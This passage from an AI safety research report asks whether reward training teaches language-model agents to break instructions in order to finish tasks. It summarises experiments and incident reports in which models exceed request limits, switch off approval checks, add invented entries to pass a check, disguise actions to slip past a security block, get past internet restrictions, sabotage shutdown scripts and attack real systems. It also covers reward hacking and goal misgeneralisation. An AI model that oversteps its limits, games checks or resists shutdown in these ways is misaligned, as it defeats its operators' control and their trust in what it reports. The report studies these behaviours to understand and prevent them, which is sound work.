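The trained model's behavior still depended partly on what the instructions said. On 24 new API tasks, the model made profitable violations in 68 of 96 attempts under the usual limit on external requests, but in only 12 of 96 when Shen changed the instructions to allow none. A general loss of obedience would not explain this difference well. The model may have learned to treat a limit as something it could exceed, while a complete ban may have been either clearer or too unlike its training tasks to trigger the habit.

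Shen trained one model per condition, so some of the difference between mixtures may be due to chance. The large increases are less likely to be due to chance, but it is unknown how often ordinary training data contains conflicts between instructions and the final reward.

### What a penalty has to outweigh

Shen also trained models with a *path penalty*, a deduction for breaking a rule on the way, whatever the final result. Any violation in the record of a run reduced its final reward by 1, even if the model later put things right. For the best obedient run to earn more than the best rule-breaking one, the penalty has to satisfy

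penalty > best reward from breaking − best reward from obeying.

In one of Shen's test tasks, a model prepares a billing system for release. It may use an external service only while the owner permits it, and it must publish a validation report that matches the current rules. The best obedient run earns 0.87, while a run that uses the service without permission and publishes an outdated report earns 0.91. Both runs complete all the real work, so breaking the rules gains only 0.04.

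Suppose that a model attempts this task eight times under GRPO, and that two attempts break the rules and earn 0.91 while six obey and earn 0.87. The table shows how different penalties would change the advantages:

| Penalty | Reward for breaking | Reward for obeying | Advantage of breaking | Advantage of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.87 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.87 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
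| 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.09 | 0.87 | −1.73 | +0.58 |

Without a penalty, GRPO makes the six obedient attempts less probable, even though no obedient run could have done better. A penalty of 0.02 halves the reward gap but doesn't change the training update, because dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap the same size as it would be without the penalty. Some versions of GRPO leave out this division, and there a small penalty would at least weaken the push away from obedience. A penalty of 1 reverses the gap, so GRPO makes the obedient attempts more probable.

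Failed attempts can hide the problem early in training. If two attempts break the rules and earn 0.91, four obey and earn 0.87, and two fail and earn 0.50, the advantages are 0.73, 0.49 and −1.72. Training then reinforces both kinds of success, though it reinforces obedience less strongly than rule-breaking. As the failures disappear, the 0.04 reward gap between rule-breaking and obedient successes comes to determine the advantages.

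A model may still follow the instruction when the scoring rewards breaking it. Shen ran this billing task with a model trained only on the reward from the validation task, and in the reported run the model obeyed and earned 0.86.

In the API task, the penalty worked well when training included it from the start. These are the results under the restricted allowance, except for the last row:

| Measure | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
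|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke it and earned more than obedience could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished the job within the rules | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Average real work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Average real work with a larger allowance | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model trained with the penalty still used the external service. In one pair of runs, it made 9 requests under the smaller allowance and 17 under the larger one, and broke no rule in either.

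Comparing the last two columns comes close to the test from the start of this report, in which researchers change the reward but not the instruction. Both models started from the same weights and received the same kind of instructions, but only the model that could gain from violations learned to commit them. However, the penalty both cancels the gain and teaches the model which actions count as violations, so a cleaner control would keep the limit but make the extra requests produce no extra output.

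Adding the penalty later was much less effective. Shen took a model that had already learned to break the rules and continued training it with and without the penalty. It broke the API limit in 44 of 48 attempts with the task reward alone, and in 34 of 48 with the penalty added. The group comparison may be part of the reason. If a model breaks a rule in nine attempts out of ten, then in about 43% of groups all eight attempts will break it. Each attempt in such a group loses the same 1 point, so the group's average also falls by 1 and the penalty has no effect.

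### Rules that change during the task

The allowance in the API task applies throughout, but Shen also tested the trained models on tasks whose rules change partway through. None of these tasks appeared in training. In one example, a model prepares software for sensors and obtains approval to release it. The owner then changes the validation rule and replaces the conditions of the approval, but doesn't change the software. The model trained on the task reward alone published with the old approval, while the model trained with the penalty produced a new report and obtained a new approval before publishing.

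The table gives the share of attempts that finished the job within the rules, for three kinds of changing task:

| What changes | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and approval rules | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |
| These rules and permission to use a vendor | 42.2% | 45.3% | 56.3% |
| Rules that an approval itself revises | not reported | 27.1% | 62.5% |

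The rise from 53.1% to 89.1% is large, and the models did all of the real work in both conditions. But with the task reward alone, the model in that row broke a rule in 30 of 64 attempts, and only 6 of those attempts earned more than obeying could have. It usually published with out-of-date evidence for no benefit, so the improvement mainly shows that penalty training made the model more careful about current rules.

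In the tasks with vendor permissions, violations increased the reward more often, and the penalty helped less. Violations that increased the reward fell only from 20 to 17 out of 64 attempts. In the third kind of task, they fell from 15 to 10 out of 48. Training with a penalty on one kind of rule may therefore carry over less well to new tasks in which breaking the rules increases the reward.

Even these tasks differ from the courier's shift, because their new rules govern how the model may finish one continuing job. The courier has to wait during one phase even though starting early would be rewarded in a later one. Shen did not train a language model in the courier's situation, so the experiments are much stronger evidence about constraints that stay in force than about instructions that a later phase replaces.

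### When nobody is there to receive a report

In Shen's tasks, the model can always succeed without breaking instructions. In other cases, a model runs out of permitted options and should stop and tell the user. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a 2026 online essay, argues that reinforcement learning can unintentionally train away this behavior.

The argument starts with a model that is stuck on a programming task in training. It can report that it is stuck, or keep going and perhaps cheat. If the environment contains no user and rewards only passing the final test, reporting earns nothing. Persisting sometimes earns a reward, so training can reinforce only persistence.

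GRPO gives an honest report the same advantage as a wrong answer. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is 2.65 and that of the other seven is −0.38, including any that stopped to report. If no attempt passes, every advantage is zero, so reporting is not penalized. Training therefore discourages reporting on tasks that some attempts pass, whether honestly or by cheating. An impossible task trains the model to cheat if the model can cheat its test, and otherwise has no effect on whether the model learns to report.

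Developers can add training tasks that reward the model for reporting a problem, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that these may not be enough, because a missing file is obvious within a few steps. If no training task rewards reporting a problem after very long work, a model may learn to report problems only early in a task. Even if the model at first reported problems late in long tasks too, those reports would earn no reward, so training could gradually remove them.

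Environments also vary because different companies and contractors build them. Some may reward asking for clarification, while others reward a sensible guess. The essay concludes that persisting with the task may be the only habit reliably rewarded in all of them.

When only the final result is rewarded and a model has run out of permitted methods, obeying has no chance of success. Any forbidden method with even a small chance of passing the test then has a higher expected reward than stopping.

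The essay acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that simulated users are often careless or inconsistent. Some published training methods do fit the essay's description. *OS-Helix* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers, notes that its method for creating training tasks doesn't naturally produce impossible ones, although they make up roughly 10% of two test sets. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) describes a reward for robot control that includes a feature meant to keep the model from learning to quit early. But *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) points out that other developers do train agents against simulated users, so not all training lacks users.

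### What happens to "I don't know"

The closest experiments tested question answering. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO to train four language models on mathematics problems. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. In the standard condition, all the training problems had answers, so that reply never earned a reward. On three sets of unanswerable questions, the trained models replied "I don't know" at most 16% of the time, and in most cases 1% or less.

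Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for replying "I don't know". After this training, three of the four models gave that reply to 70–99% of the unanswerable questions, including factual questions unrelated to mathematics. The smallest model barely changed on two of the three question sets. Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell by a few percentage points, and by 10 at most. These results support the first step of the argument, that training removes a response it never rewards. The experiment didn't test whether a model learns to report problems in short tasks but not in long ones.

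Rewarding the right response doesn't always restore it. Guan and colleagues trained models to combine a set of numbers into a target value, and made some of the puzzles too hard for them. Standard training, which gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, cut Qwen3-8B's refusal rate from 13.92% to 0.33%. When a refusal earned 0.5 instead of −1, the model still refused only 0.58% of the time. Its average reward was about 0.28, although refusing every puzzle would have earned it 0.5.

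The model had an incentive to refuse but didn't learn to do so more often. Guan and colleagues attribute this to how seldom models refuse during training, which leaves few refusals to reinforce. They raised the refusal rate to 37.17% by copying failed attempts, replacing the wrong answer in each copy with a refusal, and adding the copies to the training data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, did learn to refuse more often when refusing earned a reward of 0.

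The same experiment gives some evidence against a general habit of never stopping. After standard training, Qwen3-8B refused less often on the number puzzles, but its refusal rate on Sudoku puzzles, which were not part of the training, rose slightly, from 10.62% to 13.13%.

Results from a search agent resemble the predicted behaviour but are weaker evidence. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the relevant pages from a search index and made the search tool return a message that it had found nothing reliable. Search-R1, a model rewarded in training only for exact answers, said it didn't know in under 1% of cases. In 72% of its wrong runs, its reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned. The study did not test the same model before its reinforcement learning, so it can't show that the training caused this. Claude Sonnet 5.5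 and Opus 5.5 also said they didn't know in only 3.2% of cases, often because they answered from memory, sometimes correctly.

Developers have begun to treat the lack of a safe way to stop as a problem. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, reports that OpenAI named "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among the causes of an incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI proposed rewarding agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. In Gomez's experiment, eight models worked on programming problems with faulty tests. Giving them a tool for reporting faults cut the rate of cheating from 23.6% to 15.0%, and adding a written ban on cheating cut it to 5.3%. Gomez retrained none of the models, so the experiment can't show where the cheating came from. But many of the models reported the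 fault once they had a clear way to do so, which shows that they had not learned to persist no matter what.

To test the missing-user argument directly, researchers could train three copies of one model on the same long tasks, with final tests that are equally hard to cheat. The first copy would have no user to report to. The second would have a simulated user and be rewarded for reporting real obstacles, whether they appeared early or late. The third would also have a simulated user but be rewarded only for reporting early obstacles. Researchers would then give all three unfamiliar tasks in which every permitted method eventually fails. If the argument is right, the first copy should break the most rules and report the least, while the third should report early obstacles but continue past late ones without reporting them. If all three behaved alike, the missing user would not be an important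 cause.

The other useful evidence would come from the training environments that AI companies use. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* estimates that a team of four to ten people could probably find the causes of this kind of misbehaviour within a month or two, given an unbiased sample of 10% or 20% of a company's training environments. To test the missing-user argument, the team would need to count how many environments ever reward an agent for reporting failure, and measure how much work the agent can do before reporting and still earn that reward.

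## Do long-running language-model agents break instructions in order to finish?

Language-model agents sometimes break a rule to finish a long task, and they do so much more often when the prompt pressures them to finish. It is harder to tell whether they learned this from rewards that come later in the episode, because nearly all the evidence comes from already trained models whose training the researchers didn't control.

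### Jobs that the rules make impossible

At the South Korean internet company NAVER, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents three jobs that they could complete only by breaking a documented rule:

- Shrink a store of records to a size limit. Deleting everything that the manual allows still leaves the store too large, so the agent can reach the limit only by deleting records under a legal hold.
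- Release a new version of some software. The release needs an approval that the release manager hasn't given.
- Send a partner a list of customers. The list that the partner wants includes people whose details the privacy policy doesn't allow the company to share.

In every case the agent could stop, report the problem and leave the protected records, approval or customer details alone. After each run, a program checked the files for violations.

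Lee and colleagues added pressure to finish in two ways. They attached a sentence to the job telling the agent not to stop until the job was fully done. If the agent tried to stop anyway, the software prompted it to reread the request and keep going, up to six times. Across four models, violations occurred in 56 of 192 runs (29.2%) without this pressure and 112 of 192 (58.3%) with it. The same models ran in both conditions, so the added pressure came from prompts rather than training. Runs without it were still under some pressure, because the software that runs the agents already instructs every model to keep working until the task is complete.

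In four further conditions, the pressure stayed on and a scripted user replied whenever the agent finished a step of its plan or tried to stop. The silent user's message said only that there was no response. The assenting user told the agent to continue, and the delegating user added that they trusted it. The questioning user asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation. The first three models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and GPT-5.6 Luna is a commercial model:

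| Condition | GLM-4.7-Flash | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | All three open-weight models | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user, no added pressure | 47.9 | 33.3 | 35.4 | 38.9 | 0.0 |
| No user, pressure | 79.2 | 72.9 | 54.2 | 68.8 | 27.1 |
| Silent user, pressure | 62.5 | 41.7 | 37.5 | 47.2 | 16.7 |
| Assenting user, pressure | 64.6 | 33.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 | 6.2 |
| Delegating user, pressure | 77.1 | 50.0 | 68.8 | 65.3 | 6.2 |
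| Questioning user, pressure | 52.1 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 2.1 |

With a questioning user, the open-weight models' rate fell to 41.7%, close to their rate without the added pressure. The other three users averaged 53.7%, but about half of that gap comes from the delegating user. The silent and assenting users averaged 47.9%. Even with a silent user, the rate was much lower than with no user. Part of the reason may be that, in every condition with a user, Lee and colleagues made the agent pause for approval before its first change to a file or database, although the pause did not block violations.

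Having a user repeatedly ask agents for their reasons reduced violations most with the record store, where the rate for open-weight models fell from 56.2% with pressure and no user to 20.8%. The reduction was smaller with the software release, where agents released the software without approval in 97.9% of runs with no user and 70.8% with the questioning user. With the customer list, violations were no less common with the questioning user than with the delegating one.

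GPT-5.6 Luna broke no rules in 48 runs before Lee and colleagues added the pressure, and broke a rule in 13 of 48 runs afterwards. Eleven of those 13 runs involved the record store and none involved the software release, so how often a model breaks rules under pressure depends heavily on the job.

Some of the violations were much more serious than a careless slip. Agents switched off the approval check or raised the size limit instead of staying within it. One deleted protected records and then added invented entries to the index, which would pass a check that tested only whether the entries existed.

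Keeping notes recovered part of the overall benefit of an attentive user. Lee and colleagues told three of the models to keep running notes on what they were doing and what each decision was based on. With no user present, the violation rate fell from 51.4% to 35.4%, compared with 25.0% for the same models with a user who asked questions. Luna did as well with notes as with questions, but gpt-oss-20b broke the rules exactly as often as before, even though it wrote the notes in every run.

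Developers have good reason to want agents to persist. On ten hard optimisation problems with no conflicting rule, the same kind of pressure raised the share of runs with a valid solution from 60.0% to 78.9%. Solution quality stopped improving after about four reminders, so some of the pressure in the main experiment may have led agents to break rules with little benefit.

The study comes close to testing whether agents disobey an instruction to gain a later reward, but it doesn't isolate that cause. The agents could read the rules and could have obeyed them. But the test gave them no reward, and their prompts included an instruction to finish, so an agent that broke a rule may have been following the more emphatic of two instructions. Training that rewards only the outcome may produce similar persistence, but Lee and colleagues don't claim that prompts and training have the same effect.

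### Orders to stop before the job is done

In July 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported tests in which models worked through simple mathematics problems. Partway through, they received a notice that the computer would shut down. They could read and edit the small program that carried out the shutdown, and some disabled it to finish the problems.

OpenAI's model o3 did so in 79 of the first 100 runs, in which nothing told it to allow the shutdown. Palisade Research then added an instruction to allow it, and made that instruction progressively clearer. A later study by the same group covered thirteen models and more than 100,000 runs. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), some models in it sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, even under instructions to allow it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives that study's rates for three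 models. The table combines the two rounds of tests:

| Tests | Model | What the prompt said about shutdown | Runs in which the model avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o3 | Nothing | 79% |
| 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Allow it | 0% |
| 2025 | Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus | Nothing, or allow it | 0% |
| 2025 | codex-mini | Allow it, even with the task incomplete | 47% |
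| Later | GPT-5 | Allow it | 0% |
| Later | o3 | Allow it | 2% |
| Later | Grok 4 | Allow it | 72% |
| Later | Grok 4 | Allow it, even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Later | Grok 4 | Allowing it takes priority over everything else | 2% |

The set-ups differ, so small differences between rows mean little. The codex-mini figure comes from a version of the test that Palisade Research had changed in ways that made resistance more common. The most important change moved the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to give developers' instructions more weight than users', so this change should have made the models more obedient.

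Critics of the 2025 tests replied that the instructions were ambiguous. The prompt told each model to solve all the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would make this impossible, without saying which mattered more. Other researchers rebuilt the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. Gemini complied in 7% of runs with no instruction about shutdown and in 84% with an instruction to allow it. When the prompt explicitly gave the shutdown instruction priority over the problems, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. The same wording also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

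Gemini's written reasoning supports this reply. In runs where Gemini failed to comply after a clear warning, its stated reason was that it needed to complete its main task or save its progress. In 89% of those runs, the reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

Ambiguity explains less of what codex-mini and Grok 4 did, because both often disobeyed even when told which instruction took priority. Codex-mini was already instructed to allow the shutdown even if the task was incomplete, but still prevented it in 47% of runs. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown order applied even if it interfered with the task lowered its rate of preventing shutdown only from 72% to 67%.

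When Palisade Research asked models afterwards to repeat their instructions and describe what they had done, some repeated the order accurately and then described doing the opposite. One admitted disobeying the order and said it couldn't have completed the task otherwise. These accounts are weak evidence of motive, because models in other runs gave plainly false accounts, but a model that can restate an order probably hasn't misread it.

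Another possible explanation is that the models wanted to survive. Every model that Palisade Research tested resisted more when told that it would never run again, but Palisade Research thinks the models probably recognised this as fiction. In the rebuilt test, Gemini was told that a newer model would replace it, but it still complied in all 1,000 runs when the stop order clearly had priority. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time when the order came after they had finished the problems, although a general aversion to shutdown should have made them resist then too.

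We would expect the same result if the models were disobeying to gain later reward, because an agent with no rewarded work left gains nothing by carrying on. But finishing the problems also removes the conflict between the two instructions, so the comparison can't show whether later reward or ambiguity causes the resistance. A better test would keep the wording fixed and vary how many problems remain when the notice appears. Resistance should stay about the same if ambiguity is the cause, but rise with the amount of unfinished work if the models learned to protect later reward. That rise should be clearest in models whose training rewarded each answer separately.

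The effect of clearer wording doesn't rule out reward as the original cause either, because a habit learned from reward can also depend on how a rule is phrased. Shen's model learned from reward to exceed a limit on external requests, but it did so much less often when the instruction allowed none. The data fit best with models that have a strong tendency to finish, which a sufficiently explicit order can usually override. The strength of the tendency and how explicit the order must be vary greatly between models.

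*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that finishing a few mathematics problems does no significant harm. It argues that most results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. Biyani and colleagues found low rates of non-compliance in 2026 models, which also suggests that resistance is not widespread. However, their method would count an agent as fully compliant if it prevented the order from being sent, for example by persuading its operator not to send it. They also didn't test models pursuing their own aims rather than a task in the prompt.

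### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

Both companies have described agents that broke restrictions during real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) covers a model that can work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring, then paused access when the model behaved in ways earlier tests hadn't revealed.

In one case, the model was trying to speed up the training of a small language model, a task from a public competition. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal channel, but the competition's instructions asked entrants to publish theirs. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that kept it off the public internet, then published its results. Earlier models had given up when they met the same restrictions.

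Lee and colleagues describe the objective as impossible, but only publication was impossible. The model could have posted its results internally and stopped, as its instruction required. It had two conflicting instructions about where to post, so ambiguity could still explain its behaviour, although an hour of working against a technical barrier should have made the company's wishes plainer. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model's training had rewarded publication or similar behaviour, so later reward is only a possible cause.

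A second case is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. The model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on, and a security check blocked it. It then disguised its actions and said openly, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so to get past the check, so it had evidently not forgotten the restriction. This is closer to cheating on a task than to disobeying a stated instruction, but the model again broke a rule while pursuing a better result.

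Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder incidents, in which the company's Claude models acted on real websites in unintended ways. Claude bypassed limits on what it could fetch, reached data behind a fee or an access token, exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form. In many of these cases, it worked around a restriction when it could have stopped and reported it. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

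These incidents show that the behaviour occurs outside purpose-built tests, but little about how often. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs that contained them. A search for bad behaviour also misses runs in which an agent met the same obstacle and stopped, and there may be many of these.

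Anthropic has examined the possible causes of more serious incidents in more depth. In these incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to real computers during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them partly to recklessness (a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task) and partly to motivated reasoning, because the models may have kept believing that they were in a simulation despite signs that they weren't. The set-up also contributed, because Claude was wrongly told that it had no internet access. In a follow-up, Anthropic altered the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked the systems, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation.

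Anthropic suspects that part of the cause is training on tasks that a model can cheat on, or can't solve without cheating. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems to succeed at its task. The same model before this training didn't go as far, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. This is better evidence about cause than any of the incidents, because it compares models in the same simulations after different training. However, it concerns a general readiness to do harm for a high score, and doesn't test whether a model disobeys at one step to gain reward at a later one.

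### Rules that fade, drift or disappear

An agent can also break a rule late in a long run because the rule no longer influences it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this with 12 models in a simulated investigation of a software fault. Early in the conversation, each model read a policy with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, Gamage asked for a detailed report and checked it against all eight rules.

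Models kept following the requirements much more reliably than the prohibitions. Mistral Large 3 included the incident number every time, but the share of its reports without bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. In these runs, Gamage had added descriptions of 20 tools that the model didn't need, about 10,000 tokens in total. Gamage also tried neutral text of similar length on two models and found that the content of the tool descriptions, rather than their length, accounted for at least 62% of the effect.

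This pattern could easily be mistaken for a model trading obedience for later reward. An order to finish a job is a requirement, while many safety rules are prohibitions. If a model loses track of prohibitions first, it will break its rules to finish the job, even with no reward involved. Gamage found that repeating the rules in time restores compliance, which suggests that the two causes could be told apart by restating the rule just before the step at which breaking it would increase later reward. A model that had lost track of the rule should now obey it. A model that had learned to trade obedience for later reward should still break it at least some of the time.

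Researchers could also give an agent two similar prohibitions, only one of which stands in the way of finishing its task. If instructions fade over a long run, the agent should become more likely to break both, whereas an agent that trades obedience for finishing should become more likely to break only the one in its way. Using bullet points did not help Gamage's models finish, so fading explains those violations much better than such a trade does.

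Fading probably isn't the main cause of rule-breaking in the persistence study. Gemma 4 31B followed Gamage's prohibitions almost perfectly at every length, but it broke the rules in 72.9% of Lee and colleagues' runs, where it was under pressure to finish. Agents that switched off the approval check did so by changing a setting in a file containing the rule that only the release manager could change it, so they very likely had the rule in context. The comparison with Gamage is imperfect because Gamage used arbitrary formatting rules, and nobody has yet shown that security rules fade at the same rate.

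OpenAI found that its long-running model became worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, and that training it to remember them kept it within its instructions for longer. Some of the earlier violations may therefore have happened because the model forgot its instructions. The improvement doesn't prove this for any particular violation, since the same training could also teach a model to give instructions more weight.

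*Goal drift* is a broader change, in which an agent gradually adopts a different aim from the one it started with. An agent investigating a fault might notice an inefficient program, start improving it, and break a rule to do so. Under the trade, violations should serve the result that training rewards, whereas under drift they should serve the agent's new aim, even at the expense of the original task. Anthropic reports that the models in its cybersecurity incidents sometimes tried to stop but never took up any aim other than their assigned exercise, which counts against drift in those incidents. The model that published its results is a less clear case, because it had taken its aim from the competition's instructions instead of its operator's.

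Researchers could test for drift by stopping a run shortly before a violation and giving a fresh copy of the model the original instructions, the same files and unfinished job, but none of the history. The fresh copy could still gain just as much by breaking the rule. If it obeyed far more often, the long history would be the likely cause of the violations. If it broke the rule just as often, drift and fading would both be poor explanations.

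The length of the runs may also have affected the persistence study. On the optimisation problems, agents under pressure to finish made about two and a half times as many tool calls as the others. If the same happened in the three impossible jobs, these agents had more time to lose track of a rule and more chances to find a way round it by accident. Lee and colleagues could test this by sending neutral messages that keep an agent working just as long without urging it to finish.

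An agent can also break a rule because it no longer has access to it. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software that runs long jobs often replaces the early part of the record with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction to post results only internally, an agent that then posts them elsewhere isn't disobeying for later reward. This is the easiest rival cause to check, because researchers can read the summary, see whether violations cluster soon after the software writes one, and rerun the job from the same point with the missing rule put back.

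The check is less decisive when the agent writes its own summaries. If training reinforces summaries based on the final reward, it could favour those that omit rules that hinder the task. The agent would then obey every rule it could still see, having already given up the others for reward when it wrote the summary. Comparing which rules go missing would help here too. Poor summarising should drop rules about equally often whether or not they hinder the task, while training for later reward should lead the agent to drop more of the rules that do.

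### A user who would rather have the job done

People give instructions loosely, and sometimes a user would rather an assistant break a minor rule than abandon a day's work. A model that breaks a rule for this reason is guessing at what the user wants, and may be right. Biyani and colleagues' models may have been making such a guess when they explained that the task came first.

The persistence study gives this idea some support. The open-weight models broke rules in 65.3% of runs when a delegating user told them to carry on because he or she trusted them, compared with 48.6% when a user merely told them to continue. The models may have taken the expression of trust as permission. But the user had no authority to give that permission in the software job, where approval had to come from the release manager. GPT-5.6 Luna, unlike the open-weight models, broke rules equally often with both users.

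A user who wanted the records dealt with would have no use for invented index entries either. Such violations satisfy a check without helping anyone, so it is a poor explanation to say that the agent was guessing what the user wanted. The same is true of the old passing report in Shen's validation task.

Researchers could test directly whether agents break rules on the user's behalf or for a later reward. They could tell one group of agents that the user would rather have an unfinished job than a broken rule, and tell another group the reverse, while keeping the task and its score the same. If agents break rules on the user's behalf, the first group should stop. The later reward would be the better explanation if the first group still broke rules whenever doing so raised the score, but agents whose training had never rewarded such violations did not.

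## Is the agent pursuing later reward or repeating what was rewarded?

Some language models change their behaviour according to what they believe earns reward, so habit can't explain everything they do. But the best test of this varied what the models believed would earn reward, not when it would arrive, so it doesn't show that a model breaks an instruction in one phase because it expects reward in the next.

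### Three reasons for leaving early

Suppose training has already taught the courier robot to leave the dock before its delivery order comes. It could have any of these reasons:

- **Reward-seeking.** A *reward-seeker* is a model whose behaviour is aimed at getting reward, as distinct from one merely shaped by it. This courier leaves because it expects leaving to raise its score.
- **Valuing the task.** The courier leaves because more parcels will reach their addresses, whether or not anyone scores them.
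- **Habit.** Training reinforced leaving in situations like this one, and the courier repeats it without estimating what will follow.

All three couriers earn the same reward in training, so their training scores can't tell them apart. Changing the conditions afterwards can, if the courier believes what it is told about the change and receives no further training. Suppose waiting still earns 1, as before:

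| What the courier learns before the wait | Reward-seeker | Values the task | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries will earn no points today | Stays | Leaves | Leaves |
| The shift ends with the wait, so there are no deliveries | Stays | Stays | Leaves |
| Leaving early loses 5 points | Stays | Leaves | Leaves |

Shortening the episode distinguishes habit from valuing the task only if the work also stops. If scoring ended but deliveries continued, a courier that valued deliveries would still leave when told to wait. This courier might also obey after learning of the penalty, if it took the penalty as a sign of how much the operator wanted it to wait.

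Real agents may be harder to tell apart. Training can tie a habit to a cue, such as a notice that deliveries come next, so the habit may disappear when the notice changes. A reward-seeker may keep leaving because it doesn't believe the warning.

Another clue is how quickly an agent changes under new training. In Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), the AI safety researcher Alex Mallen predicts that reward-seekers would need little retraining, because they would mainly have to update their beliefs about what earns reward. If they trusted the developer, a description of the new reward might be enough. An agent that is repeating what was rewarded should take longer to change.

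Some of Shen's results look more like habit than pursuit of later reward. When rules changed during unfamiliar tasks, the model trained only on the task reward broke rules in ways that mostly earned it no more than it could have earned by obeying. A reward-seeker that judged its options well would have broken fewer rules.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Experiments with game agents had already shown that training on a correct reward can still produce an agent with the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with PPO on arcade-style games and then changed the layouts. They call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent stays competent in a new setting but earns little reward, apparently because it is pursuing something else.

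In the game CoinRun, an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin that gives a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

The agent wasn't following its own forecast of reward either. Its critic, the network that estimates continuation value, gave the highest value to positions beside the end wall. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. An agent guided by the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

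Another game rewarded agents for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agents with twice as many keys as chests. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless and the delay reduced their discounted return. They had learned to value collecting keys for its own sake. A courier could similarly learn to value getting away from the dock, and do so even before a phase in which a head start is useless.

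### Reward for the episode or for the action

Reward-seekers can also differ in which reward they want. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen describes a *reward-on-the-episode seeker*, which wants a high reward for the current episode, and a *return-on-the-action seeker*, which cares only about the return that training uses to reinforce its current action.

A courier that wants reward for the episode has a reason to leave early, since the deliveries count towards its total. A courier that wants return on the action can have the same reason, because in ordinary policy-gradient training, the return on an action at step t, written Gₜ, is the discounted sum of all the rewards from that step onward.

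This sum includes the later deliveries, so the courier breaks the instruction whenever the discounted gain exceeds the reward it gives up. With the earlier figures, it leaves at γ = 0.99 and stays at γ = 0.85. A courier that wanted the undiscounted total for the shift would leave in both cases. (Mallen defines reward on the episode only for training with a single reward at the end, so this comparison extends the term slightly.)

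Wanting return on the present action also doesn't create a conflict between one step and the next under this kind of discounting. Since Gₜ = rₜ + γGₜ₊₁, whatever raises the return at the next step raises the present return too. The return on leaving the dock therefore includes the discounted reward from later deliveries.

The two kinds of model behave the same when training gives one undiscounted reward at the end, as it often does for language models. Every action in an episode then has the same return, so both would break an instruction whenever doing so raised the expected final reward. Shen's experiments used a reward of this kind, so they can't distinguish between the two.

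The difference would be clearest under myopic training, which does not credit a step with rewards that arrive after it. A courier that wanted return on the action would wait, because leaving would add nothing to that step's return. One that wanted reward for the whole shift would still leave, although training would penalise it for leaving. Redwood Research points out that training selects for caring about return on the action when different criteria reinforce different actions in an episode.

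### Where the episode ends

How much a reward-seeker can gain by breaking an instruction depends on where its episode ends. The relevant episode is the one Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, the span over which training exerts pressure, rather than the intuitive episode that engineers have named. This span can't be longer than the training run, so training that lasts from January to July can't penalize a model for ignoring consequences more than six months away.

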